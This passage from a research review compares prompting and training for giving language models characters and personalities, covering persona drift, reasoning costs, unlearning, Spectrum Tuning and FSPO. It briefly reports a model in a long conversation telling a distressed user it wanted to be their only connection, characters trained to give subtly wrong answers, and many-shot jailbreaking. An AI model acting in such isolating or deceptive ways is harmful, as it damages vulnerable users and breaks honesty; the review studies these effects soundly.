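Several differences could explain why these results disagree with Maiya and colleagues'. GPT-4.1 follows system prompts much better than a model with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B also reached a depth of 0.96 when prompted. The fine-tuning in Personascope seems to have taught facts about the figure, while Open Character Training trains on thousands of replies in character. The Voldemort prompt also explicitly tells the model to stay in role, which is much of what the depth score measures.

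Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception. The same kind of system prompt gave it a depth of only 0.35, because it mostly kept speaking as its usual self, not because it refused to answer. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character and safety training probably caused this. If they are right, a trained character withstood a prompt that easily displaced GPT-4.1's, although an outsider can't tell which part of the training was responsible.

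A fairer comparison gives the same model the same constitution, once as a prompt and once through training. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, did this for a character that is cautious with money and other resources. Their constitutions specify exactly how cautious, by giving $x$ dollars the value

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}.$$

This makes a coin flip that pays \$100 or nothing worth about as much as a certain \$38, so the character should accept \$39 instead of the flip but refuse \$37. To train the character, the researchers had the model write replies and compared the probability it gave each word with the probability given by a frozen copy that had the constitution in its prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method works in much the same way, with a user's complaint in place of the constitution.

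All four models readily followed the constitution when it was in the prompt. After training, the two Gemma 4 models did about as well without the prompt as with it, but two recent Qwen models improved much less. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the test, for instance by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", the best trained Qwen models overtook the prompted ones, choosing correctly 90% and 95% of the time. These figures come from the best of twelve constitutions, so they overstate the typical result. The trained Gemma 31B became too cautious and made the wrong choice on every gamble close to the balance point.

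### Beyond a short chat

A character trained on chat can weaken when the model does other work. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a blog post, tested the models that Maiya and colleagues had released. In chat, a classifier recognised ten of the characters with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.94. When the same models worked as agents, using tools to complete a task and send an email, the classifier scored 0.29 to 0.55 on the emails. Chance is about 0.09. A follow-up in which the model only drafted the email suggested that the agent set-up caused most of the drop. The classifier had learned from chat replies, so it may have missed some of the character in the emails. The post doesn't show whether a system prompt would have done better.

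System prompts can lose their effect over long conversations. *Persona Cartography* describes a test that used a system prompt to reduce openness, a personality trait, in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt's effect faded over 15 turns, while the effect of an adapter trained for the same purpose remained steady. The test used only 20 conversations per method.

Even the default character that developers train into an assistant can drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the internal states of models playing more than 275 characters, and finds that the main difference among them is how closely each resembles the ordinary assistant. In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert describes one of the paper's examples, a long conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress. By the sixteenth turn, the model was telling the user it wanted to be their only connection. When the researchers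 limited how far the model's activations could move away from the assistant's, it warned the user against isolation instead. Lambert, who also worked on Open Character Training, concludes that character training alone may not prevent this kind of slow drift.

### Personality and reasoning

Open Character Training combines DPO with supervised fine-tuning, so its results don't separate the benefits and drawbacks of each. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already compared the two methods separately in *BIG5-CHAT*, using the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They first trained small models on 846,304 Facebook posts by people who had taken a personality test. They then used these models to steer the writing of 100,000 short dialogues, half showing a high level of a trait and half a low level. Supervised fine-tuning used the replies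 with the desired level, while DPO also used replies with the opposite level as rejected examples.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B on two personality questionnaires, averaged over the five traits. Answers range from 1 to 5, so the ideal score is 5 when the target is high and 1 when it is low.

| Method | First test, high | First test, low | Second test, high | Second test, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
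| Ten examples in the prompt | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 5.0 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.0 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 5.0 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 1.2 |

Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that training beats prompting, but an instruction in the prompt reached the top of the scale for high traits and nearly matched training for low ones. The trained models also had the trait and its level named in their prompts. Putting examples in the prompt had the weakest effect, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama followed instructions so badly when given examples that the researchers left out its results. More extreme scores aren't necessarily more realistic, since few people answer every question with a 5.

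The methods differed much more on tests of reasoning. The next table shows the 70-billion-parameter model's average score across tests of social, mathematical, commonsense and general reasoning and a test of truthfulness. Without any personality, the model averaged 54.5%.

| Trait, high / low | Instruction | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 54.0 / 53.7 | 60.5 / 58.9 | 54.3 / 56.0 |
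| Conscientiousness | 47.9 / 41.9 | 60.9 / 56.9 | 53.1 / 42.2 |
| Extraversion | 50.9 / 49.7 | 60.0 / 61.1 | 47.5 / 60.2 |
| Agreeableness | 53.6 / 50.5 | 60.4 / 57.2 | 49.7 / 51.3 |
| Neuroticism | 42.0 / 54.7 | 58.7 / 61.2 | 36.9 / 57.5 |

High neuroticism reduced performance the most. On mathematics, the model scored 59.8% with no personality, 59.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 29.1% with the instruction alone and 22.1% after DPO. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that anxious people also tend to do worse on cognitive tests, but the model may be acting out a stereotype that nervous people are bad at mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning perhaps avoided this because it taught the model how a nervous person talks in everyday situations. DPO also trained the model away from calm replies, which may resemble careful working more than nervous replies do.

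Supervised fine-tuning appeared to improve reasoning, mostly because commonsense scores rose from 53.7% to almost 80%. That gain is too large to attribute to personality, and the training may have made the model's answers easier to score.

### The price of a prompt

Giving a model a character in the prompt can lower its accuracy too, even if the character is an expert. Hu, Rostami and Thomason tested this in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) using MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, where a judge rates written answers from 1 to 10, the long personas improved five of eight categories. Information extraction gained 0.65 points, but coding lost the same amount.

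Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into a mode of following instructions, which helps with tone and format but interferes with recall. Consistent with this, a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. The evidence on writing is weaker. In a fuller comparison, using a matching expert persona for each MT-Bench category barely changed Qwen 2.5 7B's average score, which was 7.56 without personas and 7.53 with them, and the error margins on single categories were often around half a point.

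The loss in accuracy also depends on the model. The matched experts lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy on MMLU by 1.4 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 22, from 68.4% to 46.3%. On social science, Llama scored 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It had probably stopped answering in the expected form, since losing knowledge of the subject would only lower its score to chance. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that persona prompts have much less effect on models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but those models play personas less convincingly.

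Training the expert personas into the weights didn't reliably preserve accuracy better than prompting did. It lowered Qwen's accuracy on MMLU from 71.7% to 67.4%, a larger drop than prompting caused. Llama's accuracy didn't fall, but its MT-Bench average barely changed either, so it may not have learned the personas.

### Side effects of a trained character

Maiya and colleagues report that only the misaligned character, which is meant to give subtly wrong answers, noticeably reduced their models' abilities. It cut Llama's accuracy on MMLU from 67.4% to 53.9%. But two other characters also lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and to 47.4% with the loving one, and both drops are several times the standard error. The same two characters raised Qwen's score on a test of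 commonsense reasoning by more than ten points.

Some side effects come from the training process itself, as with much of the "personalization tax" on reward models. *Persona Cartography* trained a control adapter with a constitution that told the model not to vary on any of the five traits. The control adapter still changed how often Llama apologised for mistakes it hadn't made, almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did. Dhoot and colleagues found that all four of their risk-averse models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which was not a goal of the training.

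Characters can also bring unwanted values with them. *EigenBench* (2025) introduced a method where models judge one another's answers against a constitution, and used it to confirm that Maiya and colleagues' training had instilled the loving character. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous preprint, applies the method to all 11 constitutions in Qwen 2.5 7B, once with the released adapters and once with the constitutions as prompts. Training raised a model's score on its own constitution by an average of 156 Elo points, which multiplies its weight in the judges' combined verdict by about two and a half. Training on the mathematical constitution raised the score by 223 points, while using the same text as a prompt lowered it by 26.

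Worryingly, the model trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points on the *misaligned* constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. Prompting for sarcasm had no such effect, because the judges treated the prompted replies as obvious irony rather than the quiet malice the misaligned constitution describes. Training on any constitution except the one for goodness also lowered the model's goodness score. Prompting the model to be misaligned raised its goodness score, because the model refused to comply. The misalignment scores are the least certain, since the method gives more weight to the judgments of models that score well on a constitution, and a misaligned model may be a poor judge.

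### Taking a character away

A developer can rewrite a faulty system prompt in minutes, and the model returns to normal once the prompt is removed. This also makes prompts a weaker safeguard, because anyone who runs an open model can delete them. A character trained into the weights applies to every conversation, including those where it does harm.

A trained character need not be permanent for the developer who trained it. Maiya and colleagues store each character in an adapter, and removing the adapter restores the original model. *Persona Cartography* shows that developers can also turn a trait up or down by multiplying the adapter's weights, reverse it by using a negative number, or combine two adapters by adding them together. Larger multiples eventually lower the model's accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a small switch that turns on an adapter for expert personas only when it is likely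 to help. With this switch, Qwen kept its 71.7% on MMLU, and its MT-Bench average rose from 7.56 to 7.76.

A user who can't remove an adapter can still write a prompt, but its effect depends on the character. *Side Effects of Character Training* combined three trained characters with three prompts and found that training accounted for 78.5% of the differences in scores overall, and the prompt for the rest. Training's share was 95.2% on the loving constitution but only 42.6% on the misaligned one, where a loving prompt undid most of the misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging for safety, although it may reflect Qwen's original training more than how characters behave in general.

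Removing a character that a model learned along with everything else is much harder. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to change models' weights so that no prompt could bring out an unwanted persona, such as an impolite one. After one standard method, Llama 3.1 8B stopped repeating its old impolite replies word for word but was almost as rude as before. Its score for forgetting the persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. Two other methods scored above 73, but the quality of the replies fell to about 1 out of 100, meaning the model no longer produced usable text. A new method that targets the persona's direction in the model's activations suppressed the persona and kept replies coherent, but moderately reduced the model's general ability.

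Because these mistakes are hard to undo, a developer might test a character in a prompt before training a model to adopt it. This would catch a badly written constitution, but it would have missed the link between sarcasm and misalignment, which appeared only after training.

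## How ordinary post-training weakens steering by examples

Testing a character in a prompt, or giving the model Dana's past choices and asking for her next one, only works if the model follows the prompt. Ordinary post-training seems to make models worse at this. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss in three model families and proposed another kind of training to repair it.

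### Two jobs that examples do

A prompt might contain several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review. Any large model can already tell praise from complaint, so the examples mainly show it what task to do and what format to use. Sorensen and colleagues call this use of examples capability elicitation.

They contrast it with in-context steerability, where the model has to use information in the prompt to override its own expectations. One of their tests lists a simulated traveller's choices among three flights, with the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of each. In a published example, the traveller makes ten choices, each time picking a flight with at least as many stops as the other two. One pick is a two-stop flight of more than 14 hours for \$1,750, over a non-stop flight of under 10 hours for \$860. Few people choose flights this way,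 so a model can predict the next choice only by setting aside its usual expectations about travellers.

In the Bayesian account of examples, the flight examples have to overcome a strong prior, while the film reviews have hardly any to overcome. A steerable model also has to adjust by the right amount. After two flight choices, a taste for stops is only one of several explanations, so the model should still give some probability to the others.

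### Base models compared with assistants

To test steerability broadly, Sorensen and colleagues combined more than 40 data sources into Spectrum Suite, a collection of over 90 tasks. Many tasks use one person's responses at a time, such as survey answers, film ratings, votes in online town halls or judgments about whether a remark is sarcastic. Others contain draws from a random process, such as a biased coin, or collections of interchangeable texts, such as haiku. Every task consists of a description followed by a series of outputs, each of which may have an input such as a survey question.

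They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction-tuned versions are the assistants the developers released, so the comparison can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training. For each task, they measured how well a model predicted the next output after one example, after two, and so on, up to as many as fit in about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and averaged the results. They tried three prompt formats on each assistant and kept the best one.

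Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly raised it in 7. Nearly all the others showed no significant change. Two of the seven gains came from predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train assistants for. On free-text tasks, the instruction-tuned models predicted the real text worse in 117 of 144 comparisons and better in 2.

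The same procedure gave a different result on eight ordinary capability tests, including film reviews, reading comprehension and science questions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The assistants can therefore still use a list of examples, and the damage seems specific to tasks where the examples have to change the model's expectations. But scores averaged over prompt lengths don't show whether an assistant does worse because it starts from a worse guess about the person or because it learns less from each example.

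### Slightly less accurate, far more confident

In a test on the World Values Survey, the model received up to 21 of a respondent's answers and predicted the next one. The score was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the respondent's real answer, so lower is better.

| | Log loss, base | Log loss, instruction-tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruction-tuned |
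|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.50 | 4.10 | 42.1% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.74 | 4.35 | 41.1% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57 | 1.76 | 41.6% | 39.4% |

Gemma's accuracy fell by less than two points, but its loss nearly tripled, from 1.50 to 4.10. This means that the probability it assigned to the real answer, as a geometric average, fell from 22% to less than 2%.

This can happen when a model becomes overconfident. Suppose a question has five options, and two models always rank the same one first. That option is right 40% of the time, and each of the others is right 15% of the time. The first model's probabilities match these rates, so its average loss is 1.50. The second model gives its top option 99.6% and the others 0.1% each. It is right just as often, but its average loss is about 4.15 because it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.1% in 60% of cases. These figures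 are close to Gemma's before and after instruction tuning.

Sorensen and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a model gives its answers and how often those answers are right. It rose from 0.015 to 0.223 for Gemma and from 0.020 to 0.191 for Qwen, but only from 0.012 to 0.024 for Llama.

This matters little if an assistant only has to pick the most likely option for Dana, because the loss of accuracy is small. It matters more if the assistant books flights for her, because it should ask her first when it is unsure what she wants, and it won't ask if it is 99% sure of everything. A pollster who uses the probabilities to estimate the spread of opinion would also be badly misled.

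Overconfidence is also easier to fix than a failure to use the examples. A developer can flatten a model's probabilities by adjusting a single setting, called temperature, without changing which option the model ranks first. Because overconfidence can raise the loss, a high loss by itself doesn't show that a model failed to use the examples. The drops in accuracy, which were between 0.5 and 2.2 points in this survey, are better evidence of that.

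### Uneven steering before 2025

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) had already found that assistants are easier to steer in some directions than in others. Its benchmark tested six small assistants from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 traits, using the collection of persona statements that Bigelow and colleagues later used. The researchers put one or more statements, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work", in the system prompt as principles to follow. They then asked the model whether it would make other statements about the same trait.

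The index measures how far the answers move, as a share of the scale. If a model sounds agreeable 80% of the time before steering and 95% afterwards, it scores 0.15. With one statement about a personality trait, Llama 3 8B moved an average of 0.20 when steered towards the trait and 0.66 when steered away from it. IBM's Granite 7B moved 0.07 and 0.19.

Miehling and colleagues concluded that models resist steering along some dimensions and in some directions. But much of Llama's asymmetry could reflect its starting point, since a model that already sounds agreeable 80% of the time can't move up by more than 0.20. Llama's shifts in the two directions add up to 0.86, so a single statement could move it across most of the scale. Granite's add up to only 0.26, which looks like real resistance.

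Adding more statements usually steered the models further, but the effect levelled off, and it did so sooner in the more capable models. In Phi-3 Medium, more statements sometimes reduced the effect. Miehling and colleagues suggest that defences against many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that uses long lists of examples to overcome safety training, may also block this kind of steering. The benchmark included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training caused the uneven results.

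### Possible causes

Sorensen and colleagues suggested three causes but did not test them. Instruction tuning may give a model such strong priors that examples do not easily override them. Developers may train too much on tasks with one correct answer, which teaches a model to settle on one answer even when people differ. They may also fit their models too closely to particular benchmarks.

In a later experiment, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*) trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side of everyday dilemmas. The dilemmas reflected opposing cultural values, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. At first, the models could take either side when given a written instruction to do so. As training continued, they became less steerable and increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instruction, even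 on topics excluded from the training data.

The effect appeared with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from a reward model. A weaker KL penalty made it worse in both DPO and reinforcement learning. This supports the idea that training a model hard towards one answer is enough to damage steering, although real post-training is far less one-sided.

Dierking and colleagues also asked whether the models had lost the ability to follow the instruction or were refusing to. They described one of the two values and asked the models which action expressed it. On most questions where steering failed, the models got this wrong too. They then trained the final Llama models on these recognition questions alone, which raised both recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90%. The models largely kept their trained preference when they weren't asked for the other value.

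The recognition test may not measure understanding alone. It offers the same two actions as the original dilemma, so a model with a fixed habit of choosing one of them would fail even if it understood the description. Some partly trained models could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing it, which suggests that the habit formed before any loss of understanding. With more training, their written answers also became harder to steer. The experiment steered models only with instructions, so it doesn't show how well examples would have worked.

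Evidence from factual questions also fits the idea of strong priors. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) examined prompts that contradict something a model learned in training. Instruction tuning left the model's machinery for using the prompt in place, but reduced the weight given to short contradicting statements. A fluent, coherent passage could still change the model's answer. This pattern may not hold for personas. By analogy, a written account of someone's views might carry more weight than a bare list of their answers, but the German twins that Kinzinger and Hartmann built did better with a list than with a narrative.

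### Training on many people's examples

Spectrum Tuning, the repair that Sorensen and colleagues propose, starts again from the base model. Each training sequence contains a description $z$ and a series of inputs $x_k$ and outputs $y_k$ from one person or process, in random order. The model learns to predict each output from everything before it, by reducing the loss

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p\big(y_k \mid z, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{k-1}, y_{k-1}, x_k\big).$$

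Only the outputs count towards the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write survey questions. When it predicts the first output, it has only the description, so the safest prediction spreads probability over everything such a person might answer. By the tenth, it also has nine earlier answers and predicts better if it uses them. Shuffling removes any clue from the order. In a fifth of the sequences, the researchers left out the description so that the model had to rely on the examples alone. They trained for only one pass through about 39,000 sequences, which helps the model learn how often each answer occurs without memorising particular ones.

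This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on unusual data. A related method, few-shot preference optimization, trains on preference pairs from many users instead.

The next table shows accuracy on five multiple-choice tests from sources not in the training data. Each cell lists the scores of the base, instruction-tuned and Spectrum-tuned models, in that order. In the number game, people see a few numbers from an unknown set and judge whether another number belongs to it.

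| Test | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 42.1 / 40.4 / 42.6 | 41.1 / 40.6 / 44.3 | 41.6 / 39.4 / 41.7 |
| Opinions of UK residents | 24.4 / 22.4 / 23.8 | 20.3 / 22.0 / 23.5 | 20.2 / 19.0 / 20.8 |
| Number game | 64.3 / 65.6 / 70.2 | 69.8 / 71.0 / 70.6 | 62.5 / 67.5 / 69.1 |
| Chatbot Arena choices | 38.0 / 44.6 / 38.6 | 52.0 / 46.3 / 51.4 | 36.0 / 39.5 / 38.9 |
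| Flight choices | 41.2 / 40.6 / 39.8 | 43.7 / 40.8 / 43.7 | 42.0 / 40.2 / 33.4 |

Compared with the base models, Spectrum Tuning significantly improved accuracy in 3 of the 15 cases, lowered it in 2 and made no clear difference in 10. Its log loss was lower in 14 cases and tied in 1. On free text, it tied with the base models in 28 of 33 comparisons, did better in 4 and worse in 1.

Its log loss was lower than that of the instruction-tuned models in all 15 cases. Its accuracy was higher in 10 and lower in 5, though some of these differences are under a point. On the World Values Survey, Gemma's loss was 1.36, compared with 1.50 for the base model and 4.10 for the instruction-tuned model.

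Spectrum Tuning therefore mostly matches the base model's accuracy and gives better probabilities. Part of the lower loss may come from learning the answer format, because a base model puts some probability on text that isn't one of the options.

The worst result was on the flights, where Llama's accuracy fell from 42.0% to 33.4%, no better than guessing among three options. Sorensen and colleagues suspected they had trained the models too little, so they repeated the training with smaller batches, which update the weights more often. Llama then scored 40.9% on the flights, and Gemma's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 38.6% to 48.9%. They tried this after seeing the main results, so the new scores are a less independent test.

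The benefit was clearer for group personas. Sorensen and colleagues used the test by Meister and colleagues in which models had overestimated Democrats' interest in books. They gave the models only the group label and compared the predicted spread of answers with the real one, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. Gemma scored 0.063 as a base model, 0.328 after instruction tuning and 0.051 after Spectrum Tuning. Over seven such tests and three models, Spectrum Tuning beat the base models 10 times, tied 10 times and lost once.

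### Where the repair comes from

Spectrum Tuning also worked when the researchers started from the instruction-tuned models. With log loss on the multiple-choice tests scaled so that the standard version of the method scored 1, these models scored 2.62 before Spectrum Tuning and 1.08 after it. Their accuracy rose to slightly above the standard version's. Instruction tuning evidently hadn't destroyed whatever the models need to learn from examples, which is consistent with the quick recovery of Dierking and colleagues' Llama models.

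Much of the improvement in steering to individuals may come from practice with long lists of examples in a fixed format, whatever the examples are about. The researchers trained the base models on 3,900 sequences of ordinary capability questions in the same format. On the steering tests, these models had the same scaled loss (1.03) as models trained on 3,900 sequences of steering data from Spectrum Suite, and their accuracy was only about a percentage point lower. The steering data helped more with matching a group's spread of answers.

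Spectrum-tuned models are also poor assistants. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Gemma scored 41% after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 81% for the ordinary assistant. The model also imitates any description and examples it gets, with no safeguard against harmful ones. Sorensen and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters. They suspect that being good at chat and being easy to steer may conflict so much that developers need separate models for each.

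A separate model could still be useful for predicting what someone will say or choose. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) used Spectrum Tuning to predict how individual raters judge irony, sarcasm and the meaning of sentences. The prompts included an average of 16 to 35 of each rater's judgments.

### Keeping personas through reinforcement learning

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The training rewards only the final answer, so nothing in the reward encourages a model to stay in character. *PerMix-RLVR* treats each reply as having a style $s$ and works out what this training should do to styles. If $\mu(s,x)$ is the chance that style $s$ leads to a correct answer to problem $x$, then

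$$\pi^*(s|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s|x)\,\big[1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\mu(s,x)\big].$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to reason like a textbook, which gives the right answer 80% of the time, or like a small child, which gives it 20% of the time. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 10, the factors in brackets are 8.2 and 2.8, and the childish style drops from 50% of replies to about 25%. It can't drop below 20%, however weak the KL penalty is, because the ratio of the two factors never exceeds the ratio of the success rates, so a style disappears only if it almost never succeeds.

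The proposed remedy is to add a randomly chosen persona to the system prompt for each training problem, while still basing the reward only on the answer. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics in several ways, then tested them on harder problems with 16 new personas. They also scored how consistently each model kept to a persona in PersonaGym, a role-playing test.

| Training | Mean accuracy | Accuracy with the worst persona | Persona consistency |
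|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released assistant | 42.5% | 28.6% | 3.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.6% | 30.3% | 2.53 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers written in persona | 37.4% | 24.8% | 3.31 |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 34.0% | 3.06 |
| Reinforcement learning with mixed personas | 47.1% | 41.0% | 3.41 |

Mixing in personas raised accuracy with the worst persona by seven points over plain reinforcement learning and gave the highest consistency. Supervised fine-tuning on persona-styled answers was almost as consistent, but it considerably worsened performance in mathematics.

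Reinforcement learning lowered consistency by only 0.13, while supervised fine-tuning on the same problems lowered it by 0.66. The paper's other evidence against reinforcement learning is weaker because it compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-32B, and the two models differ in much more than this kind of training. A judge found that Llama was more like a kindergartener than Qwen was in about half of their answers and less like one in a third.

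It is also unclear why training with mixed personas improves role-play even though the reward doesn't depend on it. The KL penalty probably helps, because it keeps the model close to its original answers to prompts with a persona, whereas plain training never includes such prompts. That could explain why consistency didn't fall, but not why it rose above its starting level. The personas were all short descriptions, such as a kindergartener or a carpenter, so a model trained this way may be no better at learning from a list of Dana's choices.

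## Preference training that teaches a model to use a user's examples

Developers can also train a model to learn from a short list of someone's choices. GPO does this with a small separate network and Cai and colleagues do it with reward models, but neither trains the model that writes the replies. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained that model directly. Their method, few-shot preference optimization, puts some of a user's preference pairs in the prompt and uses preference training to make the reply depend on them.

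### Training on one user at a time

Each training step picks a user at random and fills the prompt with a few of that user's preference pairs, usually four or eight, followed by the question from another of their pairs. The step then raises the probability of the reply the user preferred for that question and lowers the probability of the other reply. Each time the same user is picked again, a new set of examples is drawn.

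The loss comes from identity preference optimization (IPO), a method related to DPO. If $h$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in DPO's loss, computed with the user's examples in the prompt, IPO's loss is $\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. DPO's loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, while IPO's is lowest at $h = \tfrac{1}{2\beta}$ and rises beyond it.

Suppose Dana prefers the alcohol-free party plan and her neighbour prefers the one with cocktails. Training on their pooled preferences would have to favour one of them. If each person's earlier choices are in the prompt, the model can get both right, but only by using those choices. Spectrum Tuning teaches a model to use examples in the same way, but it trains on people's own answers instead of preference pairs. After FSPO training, a new user's choices go in the prompt and the weights don't change.

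### What eight choices can reveal

A choice between two replies gives at most one bit of information. A fixed set of $N$ pairs allows only $2^N$ patterns of choices, so eight choices distinguish at most 256 personas. Two people who make the same eight choices get the same treatment, even if they differ in other ways. Giving each of 1,500 personas its own pattern would take at least 11 choices.

A choice usually gives less than one bit of information. If 80% of people pick the same reply, learning which one Dana picked gives about 0.72 bits on average. Singh and colleagues see such a crude representation as an advantage because it may help a model trained on simulated people work for real ones.

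FSPO has an optional step in which the model writes a description of the user and then uses it to reply. To train this step, the researchers sample descriptions from the model and mark the one closest in meaning to the true description as preferred. In one published example, the user is a 53-year-old travel blogger who wants to volunteer. From her choices, the model inferred that she values nature, human connection and personal growth, and it suggested community gardens and conservation work. Its description included some of her values but not that she travels and writes.

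### Inventing 1,500 users

Singh and colleagues found no public dataset with enough suitable choices per person, so they used language models to generate more than a million. The data covers three tasks: reviews of films and books, explanations suited to a reader's level of education, and Roleplay, a set of everyday questions such as what to do at the weekend. Roleplay has 1,500 personas, each built from an age, a gender and a region.

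The replies have to differ, because a choice between two nearly identical replies reveals nothing. Ten replies from Llama 3.2 3B to the same question had an average similarity score of 0.94, even with fairly random sampling. The researchers therefore had a model list several viewpoints on each question and write a reply for each. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints might be watching videos, buying a recipe book or taking a class. Using viewpoints and a mix of models lowered the score to 0.71.

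The choices also have to be consistent. If a description doesn't mention diet, GPT-4o might choose vegan cake recipes for a persona in one pair and a steakhouse in the next, and no model could learn to predict that. When a description didn't show which reply the persona would prefer, GPT-4o therefore picked one at random and added a line to the description so that its later choices would match.

To check the result, the researchers had GPT-4o label the same pairs repeatedly and measured the entropy of its labels. If it picks the first reply with probability $p$, the entropy in nats is

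$$H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is 0 for a certain choice and about 0.69 for a coin flip. Refining the descriptions lowered it from 0.64 to 0.13. That is roughly the difference between a 66/34 split and a 97/3 split.

Singh and colleagues argue that the random picks keep the personas from becoming stereotypes. But random picks also give a persona tastes that have no particular reason to go together. If all of a persona's tastes were independent, eight choices about food and travel would not help a model predict its taste in films, and personalisation could never carry over to a new topic. The researchers partly addressed this by measuring how often users disagreed and regenerating the data when they disagreed too much. However, this process does not reproduce the correlations among real people's tastes.

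### How much of the gain is personal

The table shows the results on Roleplay for new users and new questions. GPT-4o read the user's full description and chose between each method's reply and a reply from the untrained Llama 3.2 3B. The untrained model was given only the question. All 1,500 users are synthetic, although the paper describes them as real in one sentence.

| Method | Win rate over the untrained model |
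|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| Preference training without personalisation | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with user descriptions | 90.3% |
| True description in the prompt, no training | 90.9% |

The 72.4% win rate over the untrained model is the most informative result, because the model that achieved it had no information about the user. Some of the replies in the training data came from much larger models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, so training probably taught the small model to write replies that the judge preferred for almost any user. FSPO's win rate is 32.6 points above an even split, but the model without user information was already 22.4 points above it.

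The Bradley-Terry model gives a better estimate than subtracting win rates. If it holds here, FSPO would beat the unpersonalised model in about 64% of direct comparisons, and the version with descriptions would do so in about 78%. The gain from personalisation is substantial, though smaller than it looks from the headline numbers.

FSPO also needs enough examples. Its win rate was 65.7% with one example, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. With four examples it was no better than preference training that ignored the user, and with fewer it was worse. Cutting each user's training data to a quarter lowered the win rate to 69.5%.

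Singh and colleagues say that FSPO effectively recovers the true description, because its 90.3% is so close to the 90.9% in the last row. But that row is a poor ceiling, because its model had no preference training, while FSPO's score includes the general improvement from that training. A trained model with the true description in its prompt would be a fairer ceiling. The last row shows that even a 3-billion-parameter model can follow a description well, so the harder problem is inferring the description from a few choices. The judge used the same description, which also made the task easier.

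On film and book reviews, the researchers tested users with combinations of traits that no training user had, such as a preference for short, negative reviews. Going from four to eight examples lowered plain prompting's score from 61.9% to 59.1% and raised FSPO's from 71.3% to 73.6%. This suggests that training taught the model to use examples that would otherwise have distracted it. But more examples helped both methods for users with familiar traits, and the paper gives no error margins for changes of two or three points. A high score for taste also doesn't guarantee a good reply. In one published sample, the model was asked to review *The Dark Knight* but wrote a harsh review of its sequel.

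### Fifty real people

Singh and colleagues also recruited 50 people online, evenly split across genders and continents. Each person chose between two replies to each of nine questions. For eleven more questions, they compared a reply tailored to those choices with a reply from a model that hadn't been given the choices. Nine choices have at most 512 possible patterns, so the researchers could generate all the tailored replies in advance.

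Participants preferred FSPO's reply 68% of the time over the untrained model's and 72% of the time over that of a model fine-tuned on the dataset's replies. The researchers call the study preliminary. They chose the questions, which asked for harmless recommendations, and made the competing replies similar in length, format and number of suggestions. They also seem to have treated every answer as independent in their significance test, although each person gave several.

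The study did not show participants replies from the model given preference training without personalisation, which is the comparison that matters most. With the synthetic judge, that model had beaten the same untrained model 72.4% of the time, so some of the 68% may reflect better writing in general rather than personalisation. Showing participants replies tailored to somebody else's choices would have separated the two effects.

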